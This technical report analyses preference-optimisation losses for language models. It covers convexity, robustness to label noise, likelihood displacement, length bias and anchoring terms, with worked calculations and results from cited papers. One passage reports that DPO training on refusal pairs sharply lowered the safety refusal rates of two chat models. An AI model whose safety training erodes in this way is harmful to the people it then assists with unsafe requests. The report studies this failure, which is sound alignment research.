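A loss that is convex in the margin need not be convex in the network's parameters, which are what training adjusts. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, whose product is the scaled margin u, as in a network with two linear layers. The DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−ab)), is convex in ab. But it is 0.313 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in a and b. Deep networks combine many layers of parameters in this way, so changing f does not make the training problem convex. If the loss were convex in the parameters, every local minimum would be global and gradient descent could not get stuck in a bad one, but convexity in the margin does not guarantee this.

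A loss that is convex in the margin can be non-convex in the policy's parameters, even when there is only one parameter. Tang and colleagues built a reference policy from three bell curves and let the trained policy be the same shape shifted sideways by a distance c. The squared margin is convex in ρ, and its average is smallest at c = 0, but that average has several local minima as a function of c, some of them far from c = 0.

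Very simple policies that store one adjustable score for each complete response are an exception. Their normalising constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, so the margin is linear in the scores and a convex f gives a convex training problem. The three-response experiments in the IPO paper use such a policy. A language model normalises at every token, and those constants stop cancelling once the two responses diverge. For a language model, convexity in the margin therefore describes how the loss pushes a single pair, and does not guarantee that training finds the best model.

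### Arguments for requiring convexity

A preference loss stands in for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong ranking and 0 for a right one. The 0–1 loss is flat except for a single jump, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and gradient descent can't minimize it. Tang and colleagues replace it with a convex curve, as is usual in classification theory.

The plainest benefit is that a convex loss has no misleading minima in the margin. This also holds for the average loss when raters disagree, because a sum of convex functions is convex. But convexity is more than this requires. A loss that falls at every margin has no local minimum on a single verdict, whatever its curvature. The Savage loss, σ(−u)², is an example. Its curve bends the wrong way below u = −log 2, or about −0.69, so it is not convex. If a fraction η of raters prefer response A and p = σ(u), its average is

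η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

This has a single minimum, at p = η, so the Savage loss recovers the raters' proportions exactly, as DPO's loss does. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced the Savage loss in 2008, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, and found it less sensitive to outliers than the usual boosting losses. They argued that relying on convex losses is unnecessary.

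Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among their convex examples, but it is not convex everywhere. It was still one of the six losses that gave similar results in their experiments. At β = 10, near the best value for most of the six, it is non-convex below a margin of −0.07, so most pairs with a negative margin would have been in the non-convex region.

*Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* proposes an algorithm that reaches only local minima of a class of losses that may be non-convex, but argues that these minima can still recover the best classification rule. According to the paper, finding the global minimum of such losses remains hard.

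Convexity also makes calibration easy to test, since a smooth convex loss needs only a negative slope at zero. Without convexity, this test can give the wrong answer. LRML has a positive slope at zero, yet it is calibrated. With a 60% majority, its lowest average loss is 0.738 on the majority's side and 0.808 on the other, and the majority's side is also lower for every other majority. A bad loss can also pass the test, because a function that slopes down at zero may have a deeper minimum far to the left. Computing the average loss directly avoids both errors. A grid of 2,000 margins and 50 values of η takes 100,000 evaluations, which a laptop finishes in about a second, so the slope test saves a program very little time, although it matters for proofs.

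A further argument concerns the weight on each pair, −f′(u). Under a convex loss, this weight never grows as the pair's margin improves, so the worst-ranked pairs always get at least as much weight as the rest. That is convexity in other words, so the real question is whether it is desirable. *FocalPO* deliberately breaks the rule. Its loss is −p^γ·log p with γ = 0.05, which gives the weight

p^γ·(1 − p)·(1 + γ·log p).

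The weight rises from 0.30 at u = −10 to a peak of 0.71 near u = −2.2, then falls to 0.47 at u = 0. On AlpacaEval 2, FocalPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% with a Llama model, compared with 48.2% for DPO. With a Mistral model, the rates were 22.5% for FocalPO and 20.6% for DPO. A variant that put extra weight on misranked pairs did worse than DPO.

These results are weaker evidence against convexity than they seem. FocalPO's weight peaks at u = −2.2, which corresponds to a margin of −220 because the Mistral runs used β = 0.01. Above that margin, the weight falls as the margin grows, as a convex loss requires. Few pairs are likely to have had margins below −220, so the gain probably came from weights that vary less with the margin, not from the non-convex part of the loss.

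FocalPO's formula also carries a risk. Its slope changes sign at log p = −1/γ, and below that point training lowers the margin. With γ = 0.05 this happens at u = −20, a margin of −2,000 in the Mistral runs, which training is very unlikely to reach. With γ = 1 it would happen at u = −0.54, so a search that tuned γ could make the loss harmful.

The last argument is about staying near the reference policy. For small margins, Tang and colleagues approximate any smooth loss by

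f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ².

The middle term raises the margin. If f″(0) is positive, the last term penalises margins of either sign and so holds the policy near its starting point. This is a good reason to want upward curvature at zero, but it doesn't apply elsewhere. The Savage loss has positive f″(0), with the same ratio of curvature to slope at zero as DPO.

### Label noise and convex losses

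The best-known case against convexity comes from boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that convex potentials, a class of smooth, non-increasing convex losses that includes the logistic and exponential losses, can fail when labels are randomly flipped. As *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem, for any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a weighted vote could classify perfectly, but on which minimising the loss with flipped labels gives a classifier no better than chance.

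*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses a small version of their example. Each item has 21 features, and each feature votes for or against the item's true label. The items come in three groups:

| Group | Share of items | Features that vote for the true label | Margin after fitting with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 25% | All 21 | 2.83 |
| Pullers | 25% | The first 11 | 1.27 |
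| Penalisers | 50% | 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 | −0.03 |

A simple majority vote classifies every item correctly, though by only one vote on the pullers and penalisers. The last column shows the result of choosing the weights by minimising the logistic loss when one label in ten is wrong. This gives a weight of 0.187 to each of the first 11 features and 0.078 to each of the last 10. The penalisers' margin is then −0.187 + 2 × 0.078, or about −0.03, so the penalisers, which are half of all items, are misclassified.

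The flipped labels cause this by making large margins incur a high loss. If each item could have its own margin, the best value would be log 9, or 2.2, for all of them. Equal weights cannot come close to that, because they give the large-margin items 21 times the margin of the others. The fit therefore shifts weight away from the last 10 features, which the penalisers need. *A more robust boosting algorithm* explains the same effect through the gradient, in which mislabelled large-margin items and pullers have weights close to 1, while each penaliser has a small weight.

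Several non-convex methods avoid the problem in practice. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental support for one of them, BrownBoost. But *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) points out that such results do not show whether the robustness comes from the loss, the algorithm or the two together.

The theorem also depends on the kind of model. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects statements of it from later papers. One specifies that the loss is minimised over linear functions, while several say simply that convex losses are not robust to label noise. The difference matters for preference training. According to a theorem in *ROPO* (2024), if a share ε of labels is flipped and the model can fit every pair, the optimal DPO model assigns a preference of

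P + (1 − 2P)·ε

where the true preference is P. If 90% of raters prefer a response and 20% of labels are flipped, the result is 74%. Noise shrinks the preference towards one half, but it never reverses it while ε is below one half. Reversal requires a model whose pairs compete for the same few weights, as in the table.

A large language model is much more flexible than a weighted vote of 21 features, but it can learn individual wrong labels when each pair has only one label. *PORT* argues that this happens late in training, once the model has separated most of the correctly labelled pairs. Pairs with flipped labels then supply more and more of the gradient, and DPO tends to memorise them. So the boosting theorem gives a reason to test alternatives to convex preference losses, but it does not show that convex losses fail.

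### Non-convex losses for noisy preferences

The obvious alternatives are symmetric losses, for which f(u) + f(−u) is constant and random label flips leave the minimiser unchanged. The only convex ones are straight lines, such as 1 − u, known as the unhinged loss. This is because symmetry makes f(u) equal to a constant minus f(−u). If f is convex, that expression is concave, so f is both convex and concave and must be a straight line.

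*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* compares these options on a simple task, judging which of two handwritten digits is larger. The ramp loss in the table falls linearly from 1 at u = −1 to 0 at u = 1 and is flat elsewhere.

| Loss | Convex | Symmetric | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | No | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
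| Hinge | Yes | No | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | Yes | Yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | No | Yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | No | Yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The accuracy of the unhinged loss drops little with the first label flips, but it starts 12 points below that of the logistic loss. The two non-convex losses are best in every column.

The same paper fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with the original labels to 55.5% with 40% of them flipped, while the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid loss was ahead even without added noise, perhaps because the data already contained errors. But every method used β = 0.1, and the best β varies with the shape of the loss, so that setting may have suited the sigmoid loss better. The flips were also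 random. The paper acknowledges that real raters make more mistakes on similar responses, and its theory does not cover errors of that kind.

That theory shows that a loss does not need to be convex to rank responses correctly. It proves that minimising any calibrated loss ranks responses in the right order, and that a policy derived from such a ranking improves on the reference policy. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a global minimum, which is easier to find in simple models when the loss is convex. Symmetric losses also lack the pull towards the reference policy described above, because symmetry forces f″(0) to be zero. The experiments report win rates but not distance from the reference policy, so they do not show whether losing this pull matters.

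Hölder-DPO, the noise-resistant method of Fujisawa and colleagues, is closely related. The loss they train with is

−(1 + γ)·σ(u)^γ + γ·σ(u)^(1+γ),

and its slope in u is −γ(1 + γ)·σ(u)^γ·σ(−u)². The slope is negative everywhere, so the loss has no local minimum even though it is not convex. At γ = 1 it is the Savage loss minus a constant. At γ = 2, the value they used in their main experiments, it becomes −3σ(u)² + 2σ(u)³, which is exactly symmetric. In their film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1 and 0.94 at γ = 2. That fits the theory, since random flips move the minimiser of the Savage loss but not of a symmetric one.

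On a multilingual dataset with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model won 63% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO and 58% when trained with DPO. Hölder-DPO's advantage depends on the label noise. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the suspect pairs from a real dataset, a model trained with DPO on the cleaned data beat one trained with Hölder-DPO on the original. They expect simpler methods to do better once the labels are clean.

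The weights show what these losses have in common:

| Loss | u = −10 | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Savage | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00000001 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The last three losses give almost no weight to a pair once its margin is far below zero. But at β = 0.05, u = −2 corresponds to a margin of −40, and a run of 110 updates may not move many mislabelled pairs that far.

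Noisy labels do not by themselves require a non-convex loss, because a developer can also reduce the influence of bad labels without changing f. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile under a small change along the current update direction. This method did better than dedicated noise-resistant methods, both when labels were flipped at random and when they were flipped to favour shorter responses.

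### The dip in LRML

LRML is non-convex in a different way from the Savage and sigmoid losses. It has a dip near zero margin, where the loss rises between a local minimum and a local maximum. At very negative margins its weight is close to 1, the same as DPO's, so it does not ignore pairs that the model has come to rank badly wrong. Results for the Savage or sigmoid loss are therefore weak evidence about LRML.

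Substituting the two points, −2.3714 and 1.4401, into the formula confirms that they are values of ρ at β = 0.05, and not of βρ as Lu and colleagues label them. If ρ = −2.3714, then u = −0.1186, the exponential part has a weight of 0.085, and the loss matches the one they report:

0.915 × 0.754 + 0.085 × 1.126 = 0.786.

If u itself were −2.3714, the exponential weight would be nearly zero and the loss would be 2.46. At the local maximum, the first reading gives the reported 0.878 and the second gives 0.237.

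Lu and colleagues suggest that pairs with noisy or incorrect labels might fall in the dip. To test this, they looked at the training pairs in their film-review task, where a classifier had scored how positive each review was. Only 1.35% of pairs had margins between the two points. The scores of the two reviews in these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that the labels in the dip are probably harder to get right, and take this as support for their hypothesis.

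However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dip. Two reviews that are about equally positive are hard to tell apart, so a model trained with any loss would probably give them a small margin. Lu and colleagues' table supports this once an apparent error is corrected. It gives a mean difference of 4.09 for the 6.22% of pairs below the dip and 1.14 for the 92.43% above it. Those figures would make the average outside the dip 1.33, but the table reports 3.9. Swapping the two means gives 3.90. The pairs below the dip then differ by only 1.14 on average, nearly as little as the pairs inside it, which suggests that small differences go with low margins in general.

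A small difference also does not mean that the label is wrong. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, they would pick the less positive review about 27% of the time at a difference of 0.98 and 2% of the time at 3.9, so most labels in the dip would still be right. A count of the pairs in the dip at one moment does not show that they were stuck there, or that leaving them there improved the model.

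It is also unclear which pairs were counted. If the count used βρ, as the table's label indicates, the range at β = 0.05 would cover margins from −47 to 29, about 20 times the width of the dip.

A better test would flip some labels and check whether the flipped pairs collect in the dip more often than correctly labelled pairs with equally small differences. A second run could use a version of LRML without the dip, such as the one that divides the logistic part by log 2. If the flipped pairs ended up at similar margins in both runs, the dip would not be the cause.

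### When the dip traps a model

There is stronger evidence that the dip can do harm. Lu and colleagues suspect that it trapped the film-review model trained at β = 0.01, which kept writing negative reviews and earned a reward of only about 0.15. In the repaired formula used for that task, the dip widens in ρ as β falls:

| β | Local minimum (ρ) | Local maximum (ρ) | Outcome in the film-review task |
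|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | Converged |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | Converged |
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | Stuck on negative reviews |

Every margin starts inside the dip. To increase beyond it, a margin has to pass the local maximum, which is 1.4 away at β = 0.05 and 7.2 away at β = 0.01. The barrier is a rise in the loss of 0.03 in both cases, so a plot against u would look the same for both values of β.

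A pair can cross the barrier because what the model learns from other pairs also changes that pair's margin. Suppose these side effects shift the margin up or down at random by 0.5 per update. Random shifts partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of updates. It reaches 1.4 after about 8 updates but takes about 207 to reach 7.2, and the slope pushes the other way throughout. The slope per unit of margin is smaller at β = 0.01, but this helps little because AdamW rescales the gradients and so takes steps of about the same size.

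The pairs also affect one another. By the earlier estimate for normally distributed margins, the average update from a batch is in the wrong direction until the margins' standard deviation reaches about 3 at β = 0.05, or about 15 at β = 0.01. Until then, most updates teach the model to favour the rejected, less positive reviews.

Stopping at the local minimum is also much worse at low β. At a margin of −2.4, the model favours the rejected review over the chosen one 11 times as much as the reference policy does. At −11.9, the factor is about 140,000. If many pairs settled there, the model would probably write negative reviews.

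This account fits all three outcomes, but it rests on one failed setting, and Lu and colleagues did not publish the margins from that run. Training with GPT-4's original code would help test this. At β = 0.01, that code's local maximum is at a margin of only 3.4, close to the 2.9 at which the repaired version converged, so if the width of the barrier is the cause, training with the original code should probably escape.

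A search program can find such a barrier before training by computing the slope on a fine grid, listing the margins where its sign changes, and converting them to ρ for every β the developers plan to use. This list is more informative than a yes-or-no test for convexity, which would give the same result for the Savage loss and LRML.

A convexity test would also have passed the second label-smoothed loss, which scored worst in the DiscoPOP log. That loss is convex in the margin, so it falls steadily from the starting point to its minimum, where the margin favors the rejected response. LRML starts in a dip with a slope in the wrong direction, yet its model scored almost 1.5 points higher at the same β.

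## Losses that fall while the model gets worse

A loss that depends only on the margin stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. This is true for any f, so a loss can be convex, calibrated and correctly sloped at the start and still not penalize such a fall.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −62, and training lowers them to −70 and −90. The margin is −10 − (−28) = 18, so at β = 0.05 the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.341. Yet the model is now 22,000 times less likely to write the response that raters chose. If training had raised the chosen response by 9 and lowered the rejected one by 9, the loss would also be 0.341. (As before, calculations are this report's own unless the text credits a source.)

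Real runs often resemble the first case. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) logged the average log-probabilities while training GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs from a public dialogue dataset:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grew by 117. At β = 0.05, that increase brings the DPO loss down to 0.003, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61. The model was trained for a thousand passes over 100 pairs, which is far more than normal, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that both log-probabilities fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

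The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose together must go to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

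### Why the two responses move together

Most of the groundwork dates from 2024. Pal and colleagues reported that year, in *Smaug*, that DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, gave a more general explanation, which they call gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

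C·(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l) and C·(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where C is the learning rate times β times the weight on the pair. The dot product g_w·g_l is large when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. For example, if ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and the dot product is 5, the changes are −C and −4C. Both responses become less likely and the margin still grows by 3C. If the two norms are the other way round, the changes are +4C and +C, so a run meant to suppress unsafe answers can make them more likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which leads to the double fall.

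The shape of the loss affects these formulas only through C. So from the same starting point, any two losses with a negative slope move the two responses of an isolated pair in the same directions, and differ only in how far they move them. Every candidate of the form f(βρ) has this problem, so a search limited to that form cannot remove it. The DiscoPOP search was not limited to that form, since GPT-4's code received all four log-probabilities. Even so, none of the seven catalogued losses changes when both of the policy's log-probabilities fall by the same amount.

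Text that appears in both responses is one source of entanglement. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When the same closing words followed both labels, it became less likely, and its probability fell further with a longer ending. At the word that differs, DPO raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of the rejected one. After that word, both responses contain the same words in nearly the same context, so making them less likely in the rejected response can also make them less likely in the chosen one.

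### Where the probability goes

Displacement can also happen without any shared text. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
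|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, because the model's answer still means yes and only the capital letter or the leading space has changed. In the other three rows, the chosen and rejected tokens mean similar things, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

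DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely because of how the tokens' vectors are arranged. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with a hidden vector computed from the text so far. For a one-token answer, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", the chosen token, (1.5, 0.5) for "Never", the rejected token, and (−1, 0) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −0.5), which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden vector by twice that amount changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. If their probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 41%, 8% and 51%. The loss falls because "No" is now 5.4 times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely.

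Yuan and colleagues prove that a one-token chosen response gains probability under DPO when the hidden vector is fixed and only the last layer is trained. Their proof therefore excludes this mechanism and does not contradict these results.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that one pass of the model over the data can compute, before any training. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

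H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high score predicts a large fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses. This was tested by training a separate model on each of five subsets of 512 pairs, taken at points from the lowest to the highest in the ranking of scores. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly for every model tested, and the chosen responses in the low-scoring subsets became more likely. Edit distance, which *Smaug* had suggested as the cause, did not predict displacement.

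Their most striking result concerns safety training. They took two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in a benchmark of such requests. They labelled refusals as preferred, but for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so one refusal had to be the rejected response. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop. Refusal rates also fell when they trained only on the pairs with two refusals, or only on the pairs with none.

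### Optimal policies that favour unseen responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three responses to show which policies can minimise the DPO loss. The reference policy gives the first two responses a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second responses. The loss is lowest whenever b is zero, so a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is optimal. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would never produce that policy, because the penalty for writing a response that the reference policy never writes is infinite.

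Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately, the loss is lowest whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen one has a probability above zero, however small. As with unanimous verdicts, β does not change which policies are optimal.

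These results describe where the loss is lowest, but training does not necessarily lead there. If a policy stores a separate score for each response, a DPO step on one pair raises the chosen score, lowers the rejected score by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is never negative. The bad optima exist for this policy too, but gradient descent on that pair does not approach them. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training can reach those optima.

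Fisch and colleagues show how with a model that draws each word independently from a single set of word probabilities. Suppose it knows four equally likely words, and the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Once those scores have moved by +2 and −2, the probabilities are:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
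| the cat sat (chosen) | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| the dog sat (rejected) | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| cat cat cat (not in the data) | 1.6% | 47% |

The chosen response's probability rises to 2.2% before it falls. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar curve for vision-language models trained with DPO. The chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference policy rose early, then declined markedly after step 1,000. A short run could therefore stop before the fall begins.

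One line of code can show the direction of this failure by subtracting 10 from both of the policy's log-probabilities and comparing the loss before and after. How far training will go in that direction depends on a particular model's gradients on particular pairs, so checking the formula can't show it. The CHES score estimates that distance from the data and the untrained policy, and logging the chosen response's log-probability during training measures it directly.

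### Anchoring terms

The most direct fix is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, which gives f(u) − α·log π(y_w|x). Several methods do this, including contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and the original SLiC. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probability of the chosen response rose consistently with such methods and tended to fall with DPO.

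The strength of this anchor depends on α. With DPO's loss as f, the first term starts at 0.693 and cannot go below zero. So if the total loss is lower than at the start, the average chosen log-probability has fallen by less than 0.693/α. This limit is 14 at α = 0.05 but 69 at α = 0.01, which would have allowed the whole fall of 61 in the GPT-2 run. A test should therefore use the coefficient that the candidate specifies, not just check that an anchor is present.

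*Smaug* proposed a different anchor, DPOP, which subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function when the chosen response drops below its reference probability. If the chosen log-probability has fallen by d and the rejected one by e, the logistic function receives

β(e − d) − λd.

This is positive whenever e is more than (1 + λ/β) times d, so the loss can still improve while the chosen response's log-probability falls, if the rejected response's falls fast enough. In the GPT-2 run, e was 2.9 times d, so the DPOP loss would have improved with λ = β but not with λ = 2β. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, however, DPOP raised the chosen log-probability.

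More recent methods try to hold the pair's total probability steady. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add the penalty

λ·[log((π(y_w) + π(y_l))/(π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l)))]².

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.4 and an unseen third response 0.3. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 give the same DPO loss as 0.47, 0.23 and 0.3, because the chosen response is twice as likely as the rejected one in both cases. The penalty is 0.72λ in the first case and zero in the second. In practice, Im and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, because the raw probability of a long response is extremely small and sensitive. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the change raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by over 20% and general benchmark scores by over 9%, in relative terms.

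Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a check on the formula itself in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The KL penalty behind DPO averages the function t·log t under the reference policy, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. They replace t·log t with other functions and show that the resulting losses also solve a second problem, in which the penalty covers only responses in the data. If the function has its minimum at a t below 1, the optimal policies for that problem give every response in the data less than its reference probability, provided that some unseen response has a reward at least as high. The minimum of t·log t is at 1/e, so those responses end at about 37% of their reference probability or less. The check is therefore whether the function has its minimum at 1 or above. They prove that this condition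 is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)², which has its minimum at exactly t = 1. This replaces each log t in DPO's margin with (log t)/t. At β = 0.01, if log t is −1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, SquaredPO's loss is 0.635. If both values fall by another 1, its loss drops to 0.491, while DPO's does not change. SquaredPO's advantage may come from how early it stops driving further changes. If log t is 0 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, its loss is already down to 0.0006, while DPO's is still 0.668.

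Pipano and colleagues compared the two on a Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each version against the untrained model:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass continued to become less likely in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO's win rate never moved far from 50%, so it may have avoided the decline partly by changing the model less. Both losses used standard DPO settings.

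Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the reward differences given by a separate reward model. This gives each margin a finite target, but the loss still depends only on the margin. As with DPO, the loss on a single pair can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. They fix this with a KL penalty that grows when responses that are likely under the reference policy lose probability.

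Anchors also have costs. Fine-tuning on the chosen response teaches the model to imitate it, even when it was merely the better of two poor answers. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, measured this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk without using one leg. The table gives the average reward over 25 trained agents:

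| Loss | Fine-tuning term | Clean pairs | Mixed-quality pairs | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 3,528 | 2,766 | 1,519 |
| SimPO | No | 3,683 | 3,117 | −3,828 |
| CPO | Yes | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | Yes | 3,087 | 2,500 | 1,953 |

The anchored losses coped better with wrong labels and worse with mixed-quality data, where both examples in about a quarter of the pairs came from the untrained walker. (DPO and SimPO followed a separate fine-tuning phase.)

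Alfano and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search over losses that could adjust a fine-tuning term, among other parts. When they fixed the preference part to a logistic shape, the search always found a version of CPO, with a weaker fine-tuning term for some kinds of data than for others. Some of the more flexible losses did very well on the robot but poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these losses over-optimise when the data covers only a small part of what the model can write. Adding a fine-tuning term to SimPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 27.5% to 35.1% on one dataset and left it almost unchanged on another.

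Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding a fine-tuning term prevented the drop, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue, so none of these repairs has fully solved the problem.

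### When falling likelihood does no harm

DPO has improved many models despite displacement, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following. A response with a log-probability of −60 already has almost no probability, and many paraphrases of it would be equally good. A further drop matters mainly as a sign of how the probability of similar text is changing.

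Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the fall. In the Llama model they trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. A response can become thousands of times less likely because of one token, even if the others barely change. They suggest this is how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely.

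Whether a fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is acceptable also depends on their source. If the model being trained wrote them, Yuan and colleagues consider it unclear whether they should become more likely at all. A fall is much harder to justify if they are worked solutions from experts or a stronger model. A search should therefore report whether a candidate responds to a joint fall, but require an anchor only for data that needs one. Requiring an anchor in every case would again reject DPO, which matched SquaredPO on standard benchmarks after a single pass.

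### Longer answers

A margin loss can also fall without better answers when the two responses differ in length, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 400, and training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1. The margin grows by 40 − 4 = 36, and at β = 0.05 the loss falls to 0.153, although the model has learned nothing about either answer. If the chosen response is the longer one, raising every token's log-probability has the same effect. This fits the data of Razin and colleagues, who noticed that the rejected response was often longer in pairs with high CHES scores.

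In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two public datasets and measured the length of its answers. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of β gave longer answers.

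The formula does not predict that doubling. The reward implied by the DPO model had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the model's own answers. Because the bias appeared only in text unlike the training data, finding it requires a trained model and samples of its output.

Park and colleagues add a length term inside the logistic function, which gives

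−log σ(u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

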